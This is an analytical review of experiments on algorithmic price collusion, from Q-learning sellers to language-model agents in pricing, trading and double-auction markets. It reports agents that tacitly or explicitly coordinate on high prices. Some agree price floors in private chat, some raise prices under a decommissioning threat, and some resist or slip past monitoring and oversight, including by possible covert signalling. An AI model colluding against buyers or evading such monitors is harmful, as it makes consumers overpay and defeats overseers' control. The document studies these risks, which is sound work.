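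Abada and Lambin argue that much of the apparent collusion is spurious, because the programs stop exploring too early. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programs in this work kept too little information about the past to make threats, but still reached high prices when their exploration was limited, and priced competitively when they explored more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that a later paper by Abada and colleagues also found no collusion once Q-learning sellers explored enough.

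Den Boer and co-authors studied the inner workings of Q-learning and concluded that it would not easily lead to collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the debate, adds that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. One obvious obstacle is the time it takes, since 500,000 rounds at one price change an hour would last 57 years. A firm could avoid this by first training the program in a simulated market and then switching the learning off, as the experimenters did in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*.

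Pricing programs can also settle on high prices because they test the same prices at the same time. Suppose two identical programs always do this. Each earns 20 when it charges $10 and 8 when it charges $2.25, so it favors $10. It never gets data on charging $9 while the other charges $10. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) showed that something like this can happen with identical algorithms if profits contain little random noise. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the programs need not be identical. If each seller updates only the value of the price it has just charged, the sellers' experiments can become correlated on their own, and prices rise.

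Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute high prices to the same feature, which they call asynchronous updating. In their simulations, sellers that updated one cell at a time reached high prices. Under synchronous updating, a seller also uses its knowledge of demand to calculate what every other price would have earned, and updates those cells too. Such sellers soon learn that undercutting is profitable, and prices fall. On this view, the outcome depends on a design choice that a programmer might make for unrelated reasons. Calvano and colleagues replied that the asynchronous programs in that work explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

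An October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, makes it harder to defend the reading that the collusion is genuine. It rebuilt the 2020 market and confirmed the forced-cut result, finding that undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. It then froze one program and calculated the best way to deviate against it, over as many rounds as necessary. On average, this raised the deviating seller's profit by 17.5%. So the price war deters the one-round cut used in the original test, but it doesn't make every deviation unprofitable. The high prices survive because neither program tries the profitable one.

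Replications of the forced cut have also found responses that make little sense as punishment. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a program sometimes lowered its price again when it would have won more of the market by holding steady. In another case, a program cut its price in response to its rival, but too little to keep its customers. Its behaviour looked more like a reaction to any change in its rival's price than a strategy.

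The audit also paired programs that had learned in separate sessions, without letting them learn further, and coordination fell by 80%. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* had found the same kind of breakdown in 2022, with prices at the competitive level when programs met partners they had not trained with. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, by contrast, treats self-play training as a source of strategies that work against many kinds of opponent. The two views may be compatible, because that experiment used only a handful of whole-number prices. The 2022 paper found that programs with fewer strategies to choose from keep colluding with new partners, because they have less room to adapt to one partner's particular behavior. A marketplace that limits sellers to a few round prices might therefore make it easier for learned collusion to carry over to new rivals.

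Buyers overpay whether the programs punish price cuts or merely fail to explore. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to any such outcome, although it warns against confusing high prices with collusion in the strict sense. The cause still matters when screening for collusion. If programs punish, the warning signs are visible prices and patience. If they fail to explore, it is more useful to know how the software learns and whether the sellers trained together. After the 2026 audit, these two questions deserve at least as much weight as price visibility and patience.

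### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that sellers can charge well above the competitive price without threatening one another or making a mistake, which economists had long thought impossible. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought this line of research to a wider public.

In this model, one seller first installs a "no-regret" pricing algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. Many people regard this property as a mark of honest competition. The second seller then chooses its pricing to make money against the first. It may simply draw each price from a fixed distribution, without looking at what the first seller does.

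A small example shows how this raises prices. Suppose buyers will pay at most $1, production costs nothing and the lowest price wins. The second seller charges $1 in 37% of rounds. In the other rounds it draws a price between $0.37 and $1, distributed so that the first seller's overall probability of winning at price p is 0.37/p. The first seller then earns $0.37 per round on average at any price in that range, because a higher price wins less often but brings in more when it does. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just under $1 the best choice, and the first seller's algorithm learns to charge it.

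The first seller now wins in the 37% of rounds when the second charges $1. The second wins all the others, at an average price of $0.58. Each earns about $0.37 per round and buyers pay $0.74 on average, although competition would have driven the price almost to zero. The second seller does not respond to anything, so it cannot be threatening anyone. It could win every round by always charging slightly less than its rival does now, but the first seller's algorithm would soon lower its price too. Prices stay high because the second seller sticks to its distribution.

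The minimum price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved is a smaller share of the monopoly price than the price in this example. Their numerical evidence indicates that the share is at least 2/e, or about 0.74, as in the example. They also proved that with a somewhat stricter version of the first algorithm, neither seller can gain by switching to a different algorithm, so these prices don't result from a failure to optimise either.

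The result depends on which algorithms the sellers use. When both use common no-regret methods in the simplest version of this market, prices go to the competitive level. Chassang and Ortner (2023) and Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) had proposed certifying individual algorithms that meet the stricter standard, because prices are competitive if all sellers use them. Here the price is high even though one seller uses a certified algorithm, so checking agents one at a time would miss the problem.

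Simpler software can have a similar effect. Many firms estimate a demand curve from past sales, choose the price that looks best, and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that this routine can systematically lead to prices above the competitive level when the demand estimate leaves out competitors' prices. This happens without threats and without the synchronized experimentation that earlier papers on similar software had found necessary. *Learning to Charge More* derives a lower bound on the probability that high prices emerge under ordinary Q-learning with any number of sellers, and conditions under which those prices last.

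### Noise and the two kinds of collusion in trading

The most useful evidence on market conditions comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulates a financial market. Q-learning programs play speculators who know what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. Large orders push the price towards that value and shrink everyone's profit, so the speculators collude by trading less than they would under competition. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who look at the price but ignore news about the asset. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the orders. The speculators see the resulting price but not one another's orders.

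When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the last price is a fairly good sign of whether anyone has traded aggressively. The programs learn something close to Green and Porter's trigger strategy. While everyone is still exploring, aggressive trading is most profitable. As exploration fades, they all trade aggressively, and their estimate of its value drops. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that holding back earns more after a round with only a moderate price move. If everyone holds back, the price moves moderately again, which reinforces the pattern. After a large price move, the programs still find aggressive trading best, which serves as the punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

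In a noisier market, the price contains too little information for this to work, but the programs still end up colluding. An aggressive order that happens to coincide with noise traders buying the same asset makes a large loss. The program then sharply lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops using it, so the estimate is never corrected. When an aggressive order gets lucky, the program overrates it at first but keeps using it, and later results soon correct the estimate. Over time, all the programs drop their aggressive strategies, and each profits from the others' caution. The paper's term for this is "artificial stupidity".

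| Change in the market | Collusion through price triggers | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | increases | increases |
| Less noise | increases | decreases |
| More patience | increases | little effect |

Only the number of speculators has the same effect in both columns. In theory, noisy information about rivals protects buyers, but for programs that learn like these, more noise prevents one kind of collusion and strengthens another. An operator cannot assume that hiding prices will keep sellers competitive unless it knows how they learn. Hansen and colleagues' identical programs add a further complication, since they stay synchronized only when noise is low.

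According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, an earlier version of the paper described "homogenized" learning biases, which AI traders share because their developers use the same foundation models. In the simulations, separate programs make the same mistake even without a shared foundation model, because they learn by the same method.

The follow-up, Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the programs the ability to plan. Its market includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators can make money by trading heavily together until a bubble forms and then selling out together. This should be hard to organise, because each speculator has an incentive to break with the plan once the bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms there is little to punish anyone with. The planning programs still found the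 strategy without communicating, using a more elaborate set of price triggers. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, reports that this made prices more volatile. What language-model agents do is closer to planning than to filling in a table, so the result is a reason to doubt that better reasoning will make collusion disappear.

### Where people and algorithms agree and differ

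Two studies compare people with algorithms directly. Werner, in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained Q-learning sellers and then had people compete with them or with one another in the same market. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as more of them used the algorithm. With three, the algorithm weakened competition only if most sellers used it and the human sellers were inexperienced. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Largely the same factors made people and algorithms more cooperative. But their strategies differed, and the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or not worth sustaining.

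Both people and programs collude less when there are more sellers, but the drop is much steeper for people. Four human sellers who did not communicate reached an index of 0.06, against 0.56 for four Q-learning programs. Part of the gap comes from the markets, because the students sold identical products, so a single low price took every customer, while the programs' products differed. Still, the rule of thumb that four sellers are safe rests on evidence from people and should not be used to screen software.

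Patience helps both groups when punishment holds the price up, but makes little difference to programs whose collusion comes from biased learning.

People in groups of four or more hardly colluded without communicating, whereas all the programs described here did. Differences between sellers also seem to hinder collusion more among people. Pairs of people with different costs failed to collude without communicating, but Calvano and colleagues' programs still colluded when costs differed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) found that collusion can even increase when sellers use different pricing technology.

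People were also worse at recovering from a price war. In Fonseca and Normann's groups of four with chat, once the price had fallen below 99, it had only a 9% chance of returning to 100 in the next round, and with eight sellers the chance was 1%. The Q-learning programs returned to high prices within a few rounds, but they had played hundreds of thousands of rounds with the same partner, and much of what they learned was useless with a new one. The students had never played this market before, yet with a minute of chat most groups of four could agree on a price and keep to it.

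## Language models setting prices without talking to each other

A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a market, but a language model can set a plausible price in the first round because its training text already includes much about competition, including advice on price wars. This speed removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning experiments. A firm can also give a language model instructions in ordinary English. Using language models adds conditions that did not arise in the older studies, such as the wording of the instructions and which company's model each seller uses.

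### Small changes of wording

Most later experiments copy the design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Fish and colleagues put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. In each of 300 rounds, both agents received a prompt with their instructions, the cost per unit, a rough price ceiling, and a history of up to 100 rounds. The history showed both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. Because a language model retains nothing between calls, each agent also wrote notes, headed "plans" and "insights", that were included in its next prompt. The prompt did not describe demand, mention that the competitor was software, or suggest cooperating.

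Fish and colleagues instructed agents to earn the highest possible long-run profit, using two versions of the instructions. In the "profit prompt", they also told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the "sales prompt", they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Across 21 runs with each version, prices were above the competitive level under both. They averaged $1.69 with the sales prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' total profit was close to the monopoly level.

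The sales prompt differed from the profit prompt in emphasis, which a merchant writing a prompt would be unlikely to notice. Agents with the profit prompt consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more, so the sales prompt gave them no new information. The merchant would not learn of the risk by asking the model either, since ChatGPT answered in October 2024 that it would not help a seller collude.

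When the two sellers had different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the products differed in quality. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting and the profit prompt. The average price was $1.79, still above the competitive price despite the model's better reasoning.

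### Price wars in the notes and in the market

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their written plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its written insights and let it choose again. The new prices were about four cents higher on average, while the monopoly price was 93 cents above cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount, so deleting the insights cannot explain both results.

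It is less clear whether the agents would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, more so with the profit prompt, and interpreted this as consistent with reward and punishment. But even with the profit prompt, when a rival's price was ten cents lower, an agent's price in the next round tended to be only about one cent lower. These estimates imply that if a seller permanently cut its price by ten cents from the monopoly level, its rival would eventually cut its own price by about two cents, and the seller would still earn about 10% more than before. The agents may therefore have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would never have started, although estimates from ordinary price movements may not show how an agent would react to a large cut.

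*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* varied the prompts given to three language models selling an identical product that cost 10 to make. The lowest price won each of ten rounds. A run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when the prompt also stressed long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. This is weak evidence that personality matters, because a split of none to three between two sets of five runs would appear about one time in six even if the prompts made no difference. The sellers could also broadcast messages to one another, so this was not a test of silent collusion. The experiment did not check whether the sellers punished undercutting, which they must do to meet the paper's definition of tacit collusion.

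### Unequal patience and unequal data

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* starts with a model of two sellers in which any undercutting ends the high price for good. In this model, one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. Sellers need more patience to sustain a higher target price, because undercutting it is more profitable.

The model then supposes that a seller's rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ. The seller will keep to the high price if

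δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − collusive profit + ρ × (collusive profit − competitive profit))

If ρ is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. With the profits from Calvano and colleagues' market, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Because a seller's threshold depends on how much its rival can see, a well-informed seller facing a poorly informed one has the most reason to cheat.

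The experiments used the same market and a 32-billion-parameter open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a discount factor of 0. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if they never did.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise over the competitive price |
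|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one small model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

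Prices never settled in the two Q-learning rows. The figure in each row is the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, averaged over runs, so the sellers' average price would have been somewhat higher.

The results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the theory does not explain their size. A myopic seller, meaning one with a discount factor of zero, should not support any collusion, yet prices were 10% above the competitive level when one seller was myopic. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. The myopic seller would have done best at about $1.55, but that would have raised its profit by only about 1%. An agent that learns from its own results may never find the better price when the gain is so small.

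In a typical run with unequal data, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its price at $1.60. The other seller tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55. Demand in this market has no random variation, so the uninformed seller could have detected the undercutting from its own falling sales, but it didn't change its price. The informed seller's undercutting fits the model's prediction about who cheats. The run also suggests that hiding rivals' prices from some sellers lowers prices, though not to the competitive level.

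Telling an agent to prefer early profit is different from telling it to ignore the future. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the sales prompt that earlier profit is always better. Prices averaged $1.685 over 12 runs, almost the same as the $1.689 without that statement, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it. A firm's instruction to favour quick profits is therefore weak evidence that its agent won't collude.

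Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the final price, though prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes the larger model as a leader and the smaller one as a follower. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady at around $1.82, while the smaller one changed its price more often and averaged $1.89. The smaller model gradually settled between $1.80 and $1.85, and the larger one then moved to $1.75. With the larger model at $1.75 and the smaller one at $1.80, the larger model earns about 15% more. It led by keeping a steady price that the smaller model could follow, but it did not make the sacrifice that economists usually associate with price leadership.

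The paper repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The pattern in prices was the same but stronger, with rises of 57% for two patient sellers, 36% when one was myopic and 42% with unequal data. The 57% rise put the price at $2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge the average price, the profit index is only about 0.14 for two patient sellers, compared with 0.96 when one is myopic and 0.83 with unequal data. For this model, differences between the sellers lowered prices but brought profits closer to those of perfect collusion.

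### More sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also tested markets with three, four and five patient sellers. It reports prices 36%, 11% and 3% above $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so the published figures understate the rise in larger markets. The last two columns of the table below use each market's own competitive and monopoly prices, calculated from the same demand formula.

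| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Published rise | Rise over own competitive price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

More sellers made collusion harder. Prices took 208 rounds to settle with three sellers and 542 with four, and they never settled with five. But even with five sellers, the price was well above the competitive level. This figure is again the lowest price in the last round, so the average was higher. The profit index for four sellers was almost the same as for Calvano and colleagues' four Q-learning programs, and far above the 0.06 for four human sellers who did not communicate.

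Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, which may be partly luck. With these settings, the monopoly price for three sellers is $2.00, a round number that separate agents can easily agree on without talking.

### Which model the sellers run on

In all these experiments except the one with Q-learning programs, the sellers used the same model or closely related ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four companies. Lee used the cheapest available version of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek's model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The market was the four-seller version of the one above, with a competitive price of $1.33 and a monopoly price of $2.05. Each agent had a shortened profit prompt, the last 20 rounds of prices, and notes of at most 80 words. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200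 rounds, and measured results over the last 50 rounds. He counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
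| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

In single-model markets, changing the model moved the index from −0.15 to 0.79 while the number of sellers, their costs and the prompt stayed the same. No change in the number of sellers in the previous table had as large an effect.

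In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, so high that buyers left and the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. GPT's negative index is therefore not evidence that its sellers competed. Their notes contained rules for staying close to the other sellers but no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. GPT-5-mini's price of $2.31 in the two-seller experiment was also too high for the sellers' own good, so overpricing may be a wider problem with small GPT models.

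Results also varied between runs for the other models, which the averages don't show. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after many one-cent cuts, while the other half settled between $1.60 and $2.20. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stopped changing at $3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller made less than half the profit it would have made at the competitive price.

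Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly $3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly $2.50. Sellers running on the same model can avoid the usual problem of who raises its price first, because they may all start at the same high price, as the Gemini sellers did. They then only need to stop undercutting each other before prices fall to the competitive level.

That is roughly what Gemini and Claude did. In rounds 2 to 30, each cut its price about half the time when a rival newly undercut it. After round 30, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in only 3%, and they responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% and 18% of the time, respectively. Prices usually stayed where they were when the early competition stopped.

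### Who raises the price and who profits

A Gemini seller tends to raise prices for everyone, because it starts with the highest price and stops cutting it earlier. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the average price was $1.82, compared with $1.51 when all four ran on DeepSeek. The DeepSeek sellers gained more from this, with a profit index of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. They charged $1.79 on average, six cents less than the Gemini sellers. The profit gap was smaller when Gemini sellers competed with Claude sellers, at 0.88 for Gemini and 0.95 for Claude.

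Across the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price high and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less. The ranking differed slightly in the market with one of each model, where Claude earned a little more than DeepSeek.

This pattern could limit collusion if firms choose models by profit. A firm that saw DeepSeek sellers earning more than Gemini sellers would have a reason to switch to DeepSeek. If every firm switched, the index would fall from 0.73 to 0.24. None of the experiments let firms change models, so this is a guess.

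Lee also gives an example of what a seller could gain by cheating. When all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to $1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08, which is also roughly what each would earn under competition. The general formula gives a critical discount factor of

(0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

Lee asked the agents for cumulative profit over an unknown number of rounds, so they should have been patient enough to meet this threshold. But the formula assumes that undercutting always starts a lasting price war. If it did so only one time in five, the formula with imperfect detection would give a threshold of about 0.85. The late responses to undercutting were about that rare, and nothing suggests that they grew into lasting price wars. As in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the high prices probably resulted less from real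 punishment than from agents no longer looking for more profitable prices.

### Telling agents not to collude

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explicit ban on collusion reduces it in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival. The firms collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The experiment scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more concentrated the market was, than under competition.

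The first version of the market had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the firms might be monitored. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, rarely, suspensions. It also sent each firm its current status and an explanation of how to recover.

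| Rule | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Outside enforcement | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Each figure comes from 90 runs. The prohibition made little difference overall, while enforcement improved the score for every combination of models. The program fined firms for the same specialisation and concentration that determined the score, and sent them notices to diversify. The improvement shows that the agents responded to fines, but it is weaker evidence that buyers were better off, because the score does not measure what buyers paid.

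*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found the opposite about prohibitions. In its experiments, telling GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, lowered the average price for two patient sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. The model alone can't explain the disagreement, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used GPT-5 Mini, and in their study the prohibition raised the average score from 2.93 to 3.60.

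The task is a more likely explanation. An agent that sets one price can obey a ban on collusion by lowering that price. An agent that chooses between two products has no equally obvious way to comply, since even a competing firm makes more of whichever product costs it less to produce. The prohibition also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, which may have weakened the ban.

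Even where the ban worked, a firm would not adopt it willingly, because at the resulting price of $1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit. A marketplace operator could require such wording in sellers' prompts, but would have trouble checking it because the prompts are private.

### Whether a mix of models prevents collusion

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* recommends algorithmic diversity as a barrier to collusion, but Lee found no general effect of mixing models. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found no sign that mixing helps. Without any rule, pairs from different providers scored between 2.93 and 3.60, compared with 2.80 to 3.20 for pairs running the same model.

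The studies varied different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the largest price drops came from differences between sellers in patience, data and type of algorithm. Prices hardly fell when the sellers differed only in the size of their language model. The paper is not evidence that replacing one company's model with another's would protect buyers.

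Even the result on patience may not be due to diversity. Two patient sellers raised prices by 22% and two myopic sellers by about 0%, which averages to 11%. A patient seller paired with a myopic one raised them by 10%. Impatience itself seems to have lowered prices, since they were lowest when both sellers were myopic. With GPT-5-mini, however, the mixed pair's price was far above the average of the two matched pairs. The test of unequal data did not include a pair in which both sellers lacked their rival's prices, so it cannot separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of having less data.

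The best evidence that diversity hinders collusion comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, because each kind of seller colludes well with its own kind. But the Q-learning programs had trained with other Q-learning programs before they were paired with the language model, and such programs often coordinate badly even with unfamiliar partners of their own kind. The mixed pairs may therefore have colluded less because the partner was unfamiliar, rather than because it was a different type of algorithm.

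In Lee's results, the effect of mixing models depended on which models were combined. Compared with the average of the two single-model markets, the index was 0.25 higher when Gemini was combined with DeepSeek and 0.16 higher when it was combined with Claude. It was 0.19 lower when Claude was combined with DeepSeek and 0.36 lower when Claude was combined with GPT. None of these effects is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The market with one of each model was 0.38 below the average of the single-model markets. This is stronger evidence for diversity, though it remains reliable after the correction on only one of Lee's two tests. The low price may have come from the variety of models or from GPT's erratic behavior, since two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Lee did not test a market with one seller each of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek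 but no GPT.

The number of different models is therefore a poor measure of safety. It would be more useful to know which models the sellers use, what they write about future profit in their prompts, and which prices they can see. That knowledge would also go out of date quickly. Lee doesn't expect his ranking of models to last, because providers replace them every few months.

The experiments are also much simpler than a real marketplace. The prompts are short, costs never change, no new sellers arrive, and buyers follow a fixed demand formula. Most of the models are small or cheap. The GPT-5.2 test provides some evidence that high prices persist with stronger reasoning, but it covered only two sellers with the same prompt.

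An operator could test the actual mix of models in a simulation before opening a marketplace, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. Four models can fill four seller positions in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11. He did not test three sellers on one model and one on another, so it is unknown whether a single Gemini seller could raise prices for three DeepSeek sellers. Ten models would allow 715 combinations, and varying the prompts would add more cases to test.

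## Message channels, auctions and bargaining between agents

Students in groups of four or more hardly colluded until they could chat. Language models often reach high prices without exchanging messages, so a message channel may make less difference for them. It could still help them agree faster or keep a larger group colluding.

### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. Without a direct channel, the agents matched one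 another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

The post doesn't report the number of runs, the models used, the prices charged or whether three agents behaved differently from eight. The missing prices matter most for the version without a message channel, because competing sellers with the same costs and goods also match one another's prices, at about cost. Matching to the penny is evidence of collusion only if the price was well above the cost of 10. The result with the channel is easier to interpret because the agents put their agreement in writing, though the post doesn't say how long they kept to it.

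In one run described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents with a message channel raised prices step by step, as one tested a higher price and the others followed. In another, they agreed at the outset to fix prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found that two sellers priced above the competitive level without being told to, and that communication strengthened the behaviour.

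### Chat, pressure and oversight in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and they trade when a bid is at least as high as an ask. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at the average of the matched bid and ask. The sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except in a comparison of models. When chat was on, each seller could message all the other sellers once per round.

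The table shows the average price and the sellers' total profit. Dividing that profit by the sellers' margin per lot gives a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible lots were sold, which can then be used to estimate how much buyers gained.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' profit | Lots traded (estimate) | Buyers' gain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
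| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Chat and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Chat, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

Sellers with chat asked for higher and more similar prices, and their written reasoning showed more interest in coordinating. The effect on actual trades is less certain. The average trade price rose by less than $3, and the confidence intervals with and without chat overlap for both price and profit. If the averages are right, the sellers held out for prices that buyers refused, and both sides lost. In that case, attempted collusion can hurt buyers without earning the sellers anything, and a collusion index based on profit would miss it.

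The pressure came from a message in which the seller's chief executive said the company tracked the average price of closed trades and would decommission an agent without healthy margins. This raised the price to about $96. But the message rewarded a high price per trade, regardless of the number of trades, so each seller could have obeyed it by refusing to sell cheaply, without considering what the other sellers did. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility.

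In the oversight condition, sellers were warned that they could lose their trading licence for colluding, and a second language model scored their messages. If it ever gave the highest score, the sellers could send only very short messages from then on. The price fell below the level without chat, but the experiment cannot show whether the warning, the monitoring or the restriction was responsible. When the sellers were under pressure from the chief executive, oversight made almost no difference to the price.

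Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the effect of oversight depends on the model. In their two-seller market, vetoing prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and asking for one revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under every intervention. Monitoring messages is also limited in general because agents may signal to one another covertly, as Reid and colleagues note.

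In the double auction, five sellers offer one lot each and five buyers want one each, so supply equals demand at every price from $80 to $100. A seller that already makes a sale each round gains nothing by undercutting. This is a problem for the benchmark Agrawal and colleagues use, which treats $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reran the auction with the newer GPT-6-Luna, seller chat and the same pressure. After 20 rounds, only one of five sessions was trading above $92. The others were between $86.68 and $90.50, so the earlier price of $96 was not typical of the newer model. The paper then continued each session for ten more rounds in several versions, including one that removed the pressure and one that also erased the sellers' memories and chat. The price held in every version. Sellers whose memories had been erased read the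 public record of trades and matched the last price.

The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment could rely on memory to keep prices high after chat ended, but here the public record was enough. Shutting a message channel while leaving old prices on display may therefore have no effect, at least in a market where nobody gains by undercutting.

### Which models propose cartels

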